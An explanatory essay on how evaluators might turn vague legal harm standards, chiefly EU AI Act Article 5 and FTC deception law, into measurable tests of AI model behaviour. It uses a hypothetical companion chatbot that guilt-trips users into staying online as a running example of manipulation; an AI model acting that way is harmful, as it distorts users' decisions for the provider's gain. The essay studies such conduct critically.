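# Turning vague legal harm standards into measurable tests of AI model behaviour

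## What do the legal standards say, and why are they vague?

Laws on artificial intelligence forbid harms in broad words, such as "materially distorting" someone's behaviour or treating people in a way that is "disproportionate" to what they did. Evaluators, the people who test how AI models behave, measure much narrower things, such as the share of conversations in which a model deceived a user or the gap between the loan offers it made to two groups. They do this by running the model many times under fixed conditions and recording its outputs. Anyone who wants to use these measurements to judge whether a model breaks the law first has to decide what the legal words mean in practice.

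The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world. The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk and bans a short list of practices, set out in Article 5. The first three points on that list, (a) to (c), cover manipulation, exploitation and social scoring, and they contain some of the vaguest language in the Act.

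### Three prohibitions and their elements

Point (a) of Article 5(1) bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely to result. Point (b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", under the same conditions of distortion and harm. Point (c) bans rating people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics if the rating leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment than their conduct warrants.

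Lawyers break a provision like this into elements, the separate conditions that must all hold before it applies.

| Element | (a) Manipulation | (b) Exploitation | (c) Social scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | Same | Same |
| Conduct | Subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Evaluating or classifying people over a certain period, by social behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics |
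| Objective or effect | Materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorting the behaviour of the vulnerable person, or of someone in the vulnerable group | No such element |
| Consequence | A decision that people would not otherwise have taken | No separate wording | Unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated social context, or unjustified or disproportionate, or both |
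| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No such element |

A ban applies only if a case meets every one of its elements, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Evidence that a model lies in half of its conversations does not by itself establish a breach of point (a), because it does not show that the lies changed a decision or made serious harm likely.

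An evaluator who designs a test from a summary of these lists may test for conditions that differ from those in the law. The same German page wrongly adds the technique element from point (a) to point (b), which implies that exploitation requires subliminal or deceptive methods. The statute contains no such condition, so pressuring a child openly could qualify. The overview table in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) makes a smaller error of the same kind by shortening "materially distorting" to "distorting", which omits the word that sets the threshold.

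Points (a) and (b) each cover systems with either the "objective" or the "effect" of distorting behaviour. A provider who builds a system to distort behaviour can therefore fall under the ban even if no experiment detects a distortion, and the design documents may be better evidence of that objective than the model's outputs. A provider who had no such intention can also fall under the ban if the system distorts behaviour. However, point (a) requires the technique itself to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, which is hard to reconcile with a ban that can apply because of effect alone.

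Significant harm is an element of points (a) and (b) only. The Commission's guidelines place manipulative and exploitative systems outside the ban if they are unlikely to cause such harm. Under point (c), if a landlord turns away a tenant because of a score based on the tenant's shopping history, the refusal is itself the unfavourable treatment, and the tenant does not have to show any further injury.

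Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans practices that involve AI *systems*, meaning products that people can use, but evaluators often test a *model*, the trained network inside the product. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, notes that the Commission's guidelines extend the bans to general-purpose systems such as chatbots, but discuss systems and not the underlying models. A company can put the same model in a tutoring app for children or in a debt-collection service, with different instructions and users, and Article 5 may apply differently to each. The Act also excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions, so an evaluator who provokes a prototype into manipulating a simulated user does not breach Article 5 by doing so.

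### Open texture

The elements remain imprecise even when read carefully. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why in a 1958 essay and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but Hart also asked about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, and a dictionary can't settle whether the rule covers them. He called this open texture. A legal word has clear cases, but however carefully someone drafts it, other cases still require judgement.

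Hart traced the problem to two limits on the people who write laws. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully settled what they want. In his example, lawmakers banned vehicles from a park because they wanted quiet and safe paths. They had not weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so an official deciding whether the ban covers the toy car has to weigh them.

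The American jurist Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the clear cases depend on purpose. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the legislators who banned vehicles wanted to keep it out. Fuller's point is a bigger problem for AI testing than Hart's. Hart's toy cars only mean that some outputs will be hard to label. If Fuller is right, an evaluator can label every output correctly by the plain meaning of a word and still flag conduct that the legislators did not want to forbid.

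Point (a) has clear cases and borderline ones. The Bundesnetzagentur's examples include chatbots that promote self-harm, and few people would argue about those. A harder case is a companion chatbot that tells a user how much it will miss them whenever they try to log off. If the user stays another twenty minutes, their behaviour has changed, and the chatbot's message may well have caused it, but it is unclear whether the change is "material". Twenty minutes might not matter to one person, but for another it might add up to a lost night's sleep after a month. Two people could agree on every fact in the logs and still disagree about whether the change is material.

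Redrafting has not removed the vagueness. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned subliminal techniques that a provider used "in order to" distort behaviour materially, where physical or psychological harm was likely. Critics found the article unclear, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a longer version. The final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, applies to effects as well as aims, and specifies that the distortion must work by impairing people's ability to decide. This structure is better, but "appreciably", "informed" and "significant" are vague too. In the preamble, reproduced on the Commission's *Recital 29* page, the legislators explain significant harm with another vague phrase, "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests.

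### Why legislators choose standards

Open texture affects all legal language, but legislators can choose how much of it to accept. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, fixes its content in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves its content to be judged case by case. Article 5 contains both. The police may use live biometric identification to search for a suspect only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, and in an emergency they must request authorisation within 24 hours. The sentence and the deadline can be checked directly, but the word "materially" has to be applied case by case.

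Legislators have a good reason to avoid numbers where conduct is too varied and changes too quickly to list. When the US Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 and gave it power over "unfair methods of competition", a House of Representatives report defended the vague phrase by arguing that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field". The report added that if Congress had banned every unfair practice then known, it would immediately have had to start again. Drafters of AI law face the same difficulty with products that change faster.

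A fixed threshold also invites evasion, because the party with the best measurements usually has a reason to stay just below it. Suppose Article 5 banned any system that changed the purchases of more than 10% of its users. A provider could tune its sales assistant to change the purchases of only 9%. The same threshold would ban a budgeting app that talked a fifth of its users out of ruinous loans. A rule tends to allow harmful conduct just below its threshold and prohibit harmless conduct above it.

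On the other side, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between rules and standards is largely about when the work of determining what the law requires is done. Legislators who write a rule do that work once, at the start. Under a standard, everyone who has to comply must do it, as must every authority that decides a case. On that reasoning, standards suit conduct that is rare or varies widely from case to case, while rules suit conduct that recurs in much the same form. AI manipulation fits neither description neatly. The products vary enormously, but a single chatbot may hold millions of similar conversations a day, and such repetition normally favours a rule.

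Article 5 of the EU AI Act leaves a great deal of room for interpretation, so companies and public bodies have to work out for themselves which uses are still lawful, heise online's *AI Act in practice* reported. A wrong guess can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When several regulators apply the same vague phrase, they may well interpret it differently. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of Ireland, whose draft law of February 2026 divides the prohibitions among the central bank, the workplace relations commission, the media regulator and the data protection authority.

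EU legislators have nonetheless kept writing standards. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if a provider's system could foreseeably produce such material, the ban on selling the system does not apply if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The text also includes something close to a rule, under which altering a picture does not count as manipulation if the change neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor alters the nature of any sexual activity shown.

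Vague standards appear in many areas of law. US federal law forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and a 2010 consumer finance law also forbids "abusive" ones, including those that take "unreasonable advantage" of a customer's lack of understanding. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer can defend a practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage by showing that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

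### Where the law stands in December 2026

The prohibitions in points (a) to (c) have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published its guidelines two days later (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025) and formally adopted them that July, according to the Italian biolaw site BioDiritto (*Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, 2025). At well over a hundred pages, the guidelines are the most detailed official reading of Article 5, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also describes its examples as only indicative and calls for case-by-case assessment, so a system is not unlawful just because it resembles a listed example.

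The Commission promised to review the guidelines regularly, but it does not appear to have revised them for points (a) to (c). In October 2026 its overview of the Act still linked to the February 2025 publication. The 2026 amendment also left the wording of those points unchanged. New guidance is being prepared only for the image bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. Comments on the draft guidance close on 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report.

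Enforcement came later than the bans, and in stages. National authorities could act on Article 5 from 2 August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Those powers concern a separate set of duties on model providers, so press coverage that treats that date as the start of enforcement can mislead. For Article 5, the 2026 amendment matters more. It makes the Commission's AI Office the sole enforcer, with some exceptions, where one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, as is the case for most of the best-known chatbots.

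There are few decisions under Article 5 so far. The Future of Privacy Forum found in early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, that no authority had announced any action under the article. That September, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in trades including telemarketing. But an inspection does not give a court's interpretation of the wording. No fine under points (a) to (c) appears to have become public, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on any of them, so an evaluator who picks a threshold for "materially" today has no judgment to check it against.

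## How does a legal phrase become a measurement?

With no judgment to copy from, an evaluator has to work out how to turn the statute into a number, which takes six steps. The evaluator splits the provision into elements, fixes one meaning for each element, chooses something observable that corresponds to that meaning, builds an instrument to record it, computes a score, and sets a threshold between pass and fail. Every step involves a legal decision, even those that look technical, and evaluators can easily make one without noticing.

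### Four levels between a word and a score

Political scientists faced the same problem when they tried to score countries on democracy. Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2002) divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word, including conflicting meanings. The systematised concept is one of those meanings, stated as an explicit definition. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases under that definition, and scores are the results.

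The levels separate disputes about how a concept is measured from disputes about what it means. Suppose an index gives Mexico in the 1990s five points out of ten for democracy. One critic might object that the index handles disputed elections badly. Another might object that it ignores social equality, which they consider essential to democracy. Better data could resolve only the first objection. Adcock and Collier call a measurement valid if its scores capture the systematised concept, and they treat the choice of that concept as a separate debate.

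A political scientist can choose any defensible definition of democracy and state it, but an evaluator who tests for legal compliance has less freedom because the Court of Justice decides what "materially distorting" means. A test can therefore be valid in Adcock and Collier's sense but of little use in court if the judges adopt a different definition.

| Step | Level | Who decides in practice | Legal choice |
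|---|---|---|---|
| Split the provision into elements | Background concept | Lawyers | Which conditions the test covers and which need other evidence |
| Fix one meaning | Systematised concept | The evaluator, until a court rules | What the word means |
| Choose an observable | Indicator | The evaluator | What counts as evidence of the element |
| Build the instrument | Indicator | Engineers and annotators | Whose judgement counts |
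| Compute a score | Score | Engineers | Whether serious effects on a few people can average out |
| Set a threshold | None of the four | The provider, then a regulator or court | How much is too much |

To test the companion chatbot that tells users how much it will miss them when they try to log off, an evaluator might begin with one element of point (a), the impairment of people's ability to make an informed decision. The evaluator must then define "informed". On a narrow reading, users are informed if they know how late it is and what they will lose by staying online. On a wider reading, they must also understand that the company uses the message to keep them online. The same chatbot could pass on the narrow reading and fail on the wider one, so the choice of definition could determine the result before anyone collects data.

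The easiest thing to measure is how many more minutes users stay than a control group that gets a plain goodbye. This can show that the message changed behaviour, but not that it impaired a decision, since some users may stay because they are enjoying the conversation. Asking users what they thought the message was for would test the legal element more directly, but it costs more and depends on honest, self-aware answers.

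An evaluator who also wants to label which messages put pressure on users has to decide who applies the labels. In *Position*, which adapted the four levels to generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) discuss this choice for text that demeans social groups. Linguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers are cheap but may need more training. In a legal test, the choice also determines whose view counts. EU consumer law judges a practice by the average consumer, who is reasonably informed, observant and circumspect, and a trained linguist notices far more than that person does. Many evaluators now use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's outputs. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that people have adopted these judges faster than they have examined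 how well they work.

A test's designer must also decide whether to measure the average effect on all users or the larger effect on a few. Suppose 1,000 users see the message, 950 leave as usual and 50 stay for two more hours. The average is six extra minutes, which sounds trivial, but one user in twenty lost two hours. Point (a) covers distortion of the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", so a lawyer could argue for either figure. No statistical method can determine whether either figure is "material", so a provider who sets that threshold is deciding how much distortion the law allows.

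According to Wallach and colleagues, evaluators often go from a broad concept to an instrument without defining the concept. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring method) for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers who were given no precise definition of a stereotype, so each worker had to decide whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Skipping the definition is common. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, and Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, report that more than half rested on a contested definition or none at all. Slightly less than half had no reported evidence or argument that they measured what they were supposed to.

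Writing the definition in plain words first also lets more people object to it, including lawyers and disability campaigners who couldn't critique a scoring script. In their example of demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues imagine members of the affected groups pointing out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

A written definition matters more now that measurement is easier. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue that the main difficulty used to be finding any workable measure of a concept, but AI has made it choosing among many plausible ones. A provider could ask a model to draft twenty definitions of "manipulative", test its product against all of them and publish the most flattering result. Committing to a definition before running the test removes much of the freedom to choose one by its result.

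### Early definitions of manipulation

Some researchers tried to supply definitions while legislators were still negotiating the Act. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, worked from the European Parliament's June 2023 text, which banned the exploitation of "known or predicted personality traits" without defining personality. Of psychologists' several competing models, the best known has five traits, including extraversion and neuroticism, and a newer one adds honesty-humility as a sixth. Franklin and colleagues proposed protecting a person's whole psychological profile instead, including suggestibility and "nudgeability", which is how easily the presentation of a choice sways someone. But the legislators dropped personality traits from point (b).

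Franklin and colleagues defined "purposefully manipulative" techniques using three elements from earlier research: incentive, intent and covertness. A system has an incentive to influence people if this increases its reward in training. It has intent if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and gains from it. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

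An evaluator can investigate each part by examining the training reward, varying the model's options or questioning users. Because this kind of intent depends only on behaviour, it would also give "purposefully" some meaning without requiring proof of what anyone was thinking. A court might still look for the company's purpose rather than the model's. Covertness has a more practical problem because, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge, guilt trips work even when the target recognises them. A user may stay in the conversation despite knowing why the companion chatbot claims to be sad.

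They also divided an informed decision into four parts: comprehension, accurate information, the absence of manipulation, and an understanding of the AI's influence. A questionnaire could test comprehension and the user's understanding of the AI's influence, and a fact-check could test accuracy. But including the absence of manipulation makes the definition circular, because point (a) identifies banned manipulation partly by whether it impairs informed decisions. An evaluator would have to leave that part out or define manipulation without referring to informed decisions.

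They also proposed protecting preferences as well as behaviour, since a system could change what people like today and affect what they do much later. The final text still refers only to behaviour. It could cover a later change in behaviour, but a test that ends with the conversation would miss that change.

### Checking what a score means

Manipulation is a construct, an abstract quality that evaluators can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Operationalising a construct means choosing observable quantities and procedures to stand in for it. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes seven aspects of validity and adds test-retest reliability, which concerns consistency. The examples in this table apply these concepts to legal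 standards.

| Aspect | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Whether the scores look plausible | A test of "manipulative" techniques that ranks a weather app above a scam chatbot is probably broken |
| Content validity | Whether the test covers the whole construct and nothing else | A test of "significant harm" that counts only lost money leaves out damage to health |
| Convergent validity | Whether the scores agree with validated measures of the same construct | Scores for "deceptive" messages should broadly match a sound survey of how many people the messages misled |
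| Discriminant validity | Whether the scores track some other construct | A "manipulative" score that rises whenever a model is friendly may be measuring warmth |
| Predictive validity | Whether the scores predict related facts outside the test | Higher scores for "material distortion" should go with more purchases that customers regret |
| Hypothesis validity | Whether the scores support what researchers already know | If young children resist sales pressure less well than adults, a test of exploitation due to age should show it |
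| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores | If a test for "deceptive" techniques counts only false statements, providers may train models to mislead with true ones |
| Test-retest reliability | Whether repeating the test gives the same result when nothing has changed | A penalty should not be "disproportionate" on Monday and proportionate on Tuesday |

These checks give degrees of support rather than a yes or no, but some failures are obvious. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. The model behind the scores used changes in pupils' test results as a stand-in for good teaching, and it is hard to believe that the teaching had changed that much.

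Other failures are harder to see because the data are accurate. US health programmes used models to choose patients for extra care, and many of them used future medical costs to measure medical need. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A test of AI manipulation could fail in the same way if it measured distortion by how much more users spent. Poor users have less to spend, so the test would understate the effect on some of the people point (b) protects.

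Agreement between tests can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that scores from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, would probably agree with scores from other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes. They would all share the same error, since police arrest some innocent people and miss many guilty ones. Two manipulation tests that look for the same list of phrases would agree for a similar reason.

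COMPAS also prompted a dispute about fairness. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, and that putting the disagreement in mathematical terms hid it from the people the scores affected.

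Consequential validity is the least statistical item on the list, but it may matter most for law. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) points out that how people measure a construct changes how they understand it. If regulators spend several years accepting a count of suspicious phrases as evidence of manipulation, companies and perhaps courts may come to think of manipulation as the use of those phrases.

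### COMPL-AI and the attempt to cover the whole Act

Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to convert the entire AI Act into measurable tests. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov et al., 2024) describes the result as the first technical interpretation of the Act, with a focus on large language models. The researchers started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, such as transparency and technical robustness. Under each principle, they collected the relevant articles and restated them as technical requirements, in terms that machine learning researchers already used. Then they looked for existing benchmarks to match each requirement.

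For example, the fairness principle says that AI should avoid "discriminatory impacts". Guldimann and colleagues turned this into a requirement called absence of discrimination and chose two benchmarks for it. One measures how far a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex. The other measures whether the model gives similar recommendations to people with different protected characteristics. Both are reasonable to measure, but neither involves an actual employer, lender or landlord, or any reason that might justify a difference in treatment.

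The team ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have since overtaken all 12. Each benchmark gave a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, and GPT-4 Turbo scored highest. No model scored above 0.68 on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, while scores for robustness and safety ranged from 0.40 to 0.83.

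Guldimann and colleagues calculate the overall scores as simple averages, arguing that the Act does not rank its requirements. Averaging is a poor fit for law because a company has to meet each requirement that applies to it, and cannot make up for an insecure product by protecting privacy especially well. Mistral-7B scored 0.40 for robustness and safety but still reached 0.72 overall, because its scores for privacy and social well-being were close to 1.

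Some of the high scores also give little information about the models. All 12 scored a perfect 1 for protecting users' privacy, because the benchmark failed to detect memorised personal data in any of them. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge this, and call many existing benchmarks that measure things other than capabilities simplistic and brittle. They found no adequate benchmark for explainability, or for corrigibility, which in the Act concerns how easily people can correct or reverse an AI system's outcomes.

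COMPL-AI's most important gap for Article 5 is in the principle of human agency and oversight, under which AI must respect "human dignity and personal autonomy". Manipulation and exploitation threaten autonomy, but Guldimann and colleagues concluded that the principle places no technical requirements on the underlying model, so they gave it no benchmark. That conclusion seems too hasty. A product's effect on people's autonomy depends on its design and users, but an evaluator can still measure a model's propensity to manipulate, meaning how often it uses manipulative cues. Without such a benchmark, a model can get a high COMPL-AI score even if nobody has tested whether it manipulates people.

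*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader objection that existing benchmarks were not made for the risks that the new EU rules target. COMPL-AI is open to this criticism because most of its benchmarks predate the Act. One of them, RealToxicityPrompts, tests whether models produce toxic text. Branford and Kraft cite it as a benchmark that became an accepted standard despite its limitations. Guldimann and colleagues themselves warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

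They hoped their work would inform the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter requires testing and evaluation of models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. A duty to test does not establish which result is good enough. For high-risk systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness.

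### What is an "appropriate level of accuracy"?

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which sounds much easier to measure than manipulation. The Commission's instructions to the standards bodies say that accuracy here means the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, which is wider than the standard machine-learning measure, the share of predictions that are correct. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that an evaluator has to make before calling a system accurate enough, and illustrates them with software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

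The evaluator has to choose a metric. One skin cancer app advertised 99.8% accuracy. If 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is also right 99.8% of the time, but misses every cancer. Ordinary accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. An evaluator can give missed cancers more weight, but then has to decide how many unnecessary examinations are as bad as one missed cancer. Some philosophers doubt that these harms can be compared on one scale.

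Most evaluators use several metrics and have to balance them. Recall is the share of actual melanomas that the system finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that turn out to be melanoma. A common way to combine precision *P* and recall *R* is the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The evaluator picks β, and a higher value gives more weight to recall. Suppose system A has a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.95, while system B has 0.60 for both. With β = 1, B scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.46. With β = 2, A scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.60. For every 100 people with melanoma, A misses 5 and raises about 220 false alarms, while B misses 40 and raises 40 false alarms. The more "accurate" system therefore depends on β, which few patients or judges would think to ask about. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest reporting the metrics separately, which makes the trade-off visible,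 but someone still has to decide how much of each is enough.

The test data should represent the people who will use the system. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so developers try to keep the proportions of sex, age and ethnicity realistic in their test sets. Matching the proportions for combinations of these traits takes a very large dataset. A developer with less data may match the proportions for each trait separately and still have too few Black women to notice that the system fails for them. The choice of which traits to balance therefore affects the groups for which the test can detect errors.

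The last choice is the acceptance threshold. Doctors seem a natural benchmark, but the threshold could be the performance of the average dermatologist or the best one. It also depends on how the system is used. If software replaces dermatologists' check-ups at a hospital, it should arguably do better than the dermatologists. If it only gives extra help to people who would otherwise rely on their family doctor, a lower threshold may be acceptable.

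Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming standards to tell providers how to choose and document their metrics, but to leave these value judgements to the providers and, eventually, the authorities. The Act requires providers to justify their metrics and report accuracy for particular groups, so outsiders should at least be able to see some of the choices. The researchers also conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" because high-risk uses vary so much. This is a convincing argument against one threshold for the whole Act, but a weaker one against a threshold for a single well-defined task. When deciding which patients at a skin clinic a dermatologist should see first, for example, doctors know roughly how common the disease is and how serious each kind of error is.

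Melanoma detection is also an unusually favourable case because a biopsy can usually show whether a prediction was right. An evaluator testing for manipulation faces the same four choices but has no comparable test of whether a user's decision was informed.

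## How have consumer protection authorities measured deception and distorted choice?

For decades, consumer protection authorities have had to judge whether sellers misled people or distorted their choices, without a physical test such as a biopsy. Their experience is directly relevant to Article 5(1)(a) because its definition of material distortion comes largely from consumer law. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader distorts behaviour by using a practice to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", which leads the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. American law words its standards differently, and American regulators and courts have been more willing to quantify them.

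### Deception and unfairness in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) named three elements of deception. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

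The FTC does not need to find anyone whom an advertisement actually deceived, because the test is whether the advertisement is likely to mislead. It judges the advertisement's overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline if many people read only the headline. An evaluator who labels a chatbot's messages one at a time could miss this kind of deception, since a conversation of true statements can still leave a user believing something false.

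The FTC considers a material practice deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". An interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. But the FTC doesn't hold companies responsible for every misunderstanding, and in a 1963 decision it gave the example of people who believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a seller targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react.

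The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with implied claims that the seller meant to make and information about matters such as safety or cost. For other claims, it may ask for proof, such as a reliable consumer survey or evidence that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature. If a claim is material, the FTC also treats injury as likely, calling injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". Evidence that a chatbot's false claims changed what users bought may therefore be enough for an American deception case, but Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act would also require evidence of significant harm.

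A practice can be unfair without deceiving anyone. Under the FTC's policy on unfairness (FTC, 1980), an injury is unfair if it is substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In one case, a company's servicemen took apart customers' furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services. The customers knew what was happening, as do many people who give in to a guilt trip. Unfairness therefore fits some kinds of AI manipulation better than deception does.

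The unfairness test is a form of cost-benefit analysis that the FTC adopted under pressure. In the 1970s, the FTC had used its unfairness power against whatever it saw as violations of public policy, and it later acknowledged that this caused consternation in Congress. Its 1980 policy narrowed the test, and Congress put the narrower version into law in 1994.

Under American unfairness law, small losses can count as a substantial injury if enough people suffer them. An unavoidable $2 charge to five million customers, for example, adds up to $10 million. Emotional harm ordinarily does not count, which makes unfairness easier to measure but leaves out much of what worries people about companion chatbots. The preamble of the EU's AI Act includes psychological health in its description of significant harm, so an evaluator who used the American method unchanged would miss part of what the European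 law covers.

### Copy tests and net deception

The words of an express claim establish its meaning, but the meaning of an implied claim is harder to establish. As evidence of what an implied claim means, the FTC accepts expert opinion, consumer testimony, surveys and copy tests. In a copy test, researchers show an advertisement to people from its target market and ask what message they took from it. They usually ask open questions before mentioning any particular claim, because a leading question can create the belief it is meant to detect.

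A case can fail without such evidence. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. It was unwilling to infer that assumption just from looking at the souvenirs.

The raw result of a copy test overstates deception, because some people give the wrong answer whatever the advertisement contains. They may be guessing, or they may have believed the false claim for years. Researchers therefore show a second group a control version, which is the same advertisement without the disputed claim, and subtract:

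net deception = share misled by the advertisement − share misled by the control

Suppose a company advertises a vitamin drink with the headline "Don't let winter slow you down". Researchers show the advertisement to 400 people, and 28% conclude that the drink prevents colds. Another 400 see it without the headline, and 12% draw the same conclusion. The net figure is the difference, 16 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 21 points. With only 100 people in each group, it would run from about 5 to 27 points, too wide to help much in a dispute over whether the advertisement misled a significant minority.

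The choice of control can matter more than the sample size. Suppose the drink's advertisement also shows a healthy man surrounded by sneezing colleagues. If the control keeps that picture, perhaps 22% of the control group will think that the drink prevents colds, and the net figure will fall to 6% even though the advertisement has not changed. The company could argue that only the headline is in dispute, and the regulator could reply that the picture and headline mislead people together. An evaluator who compares a chatbot's guilt-tripping goodbye with a slightly milder one would also get a reassuringly small figure, because the control uses guilt too.

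The FTC can also find an advertisement deceptive without testing how consumers understand it. Kraft advertised that each slice of its processed cheese contained five ounces of milk. The company did use that much milk, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium, and the FTC found that the advertisements implied a false claim about calcium. Kraft argued that the FTC should have relied on evidence of what consumers understood. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the FTC could use its own reading where the implied claim was reasonably clear from the advertisements. The FTC did use surveys to help decide whether the claim mattered to buyers. In one, 71% of respondents rated calcium as a very or extremely important reason to buy the product.

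### How many misled consumers are enough?

The FTC has never set the percentage at which a minority becomes "significant". The closest thing to a figure comes from *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a case about advertisements for "the safe tire". A survey found that about 15% of respondents took the advertisements to mean that every tyre was free of defects or safe under any conditions. The appeals court thought it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public.

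Companies can also sue competitors for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The court does not need a survey if a claim is literally false. If the claim is true or ambiguous but misleading, the plaintiff usually has to show that the claim misled a substantial share of its audience. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a federal appeals court accepted 15% in a dispute over the name of a night-time heartburn remedy. The same court had indicated in a 1994 case, also about antacids, that 7.5% was not enough.

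| Case | Product | Share misled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Firestone v. FTC* (1973) | Tyres | About 15% | Enough, and the court suggested that 10% would be too |
| *Johnson & Johnson-Merck v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1994) | Antacid | 7.5% | Not enough |
| *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002) | Heartburn remedy | 15% | Enough |

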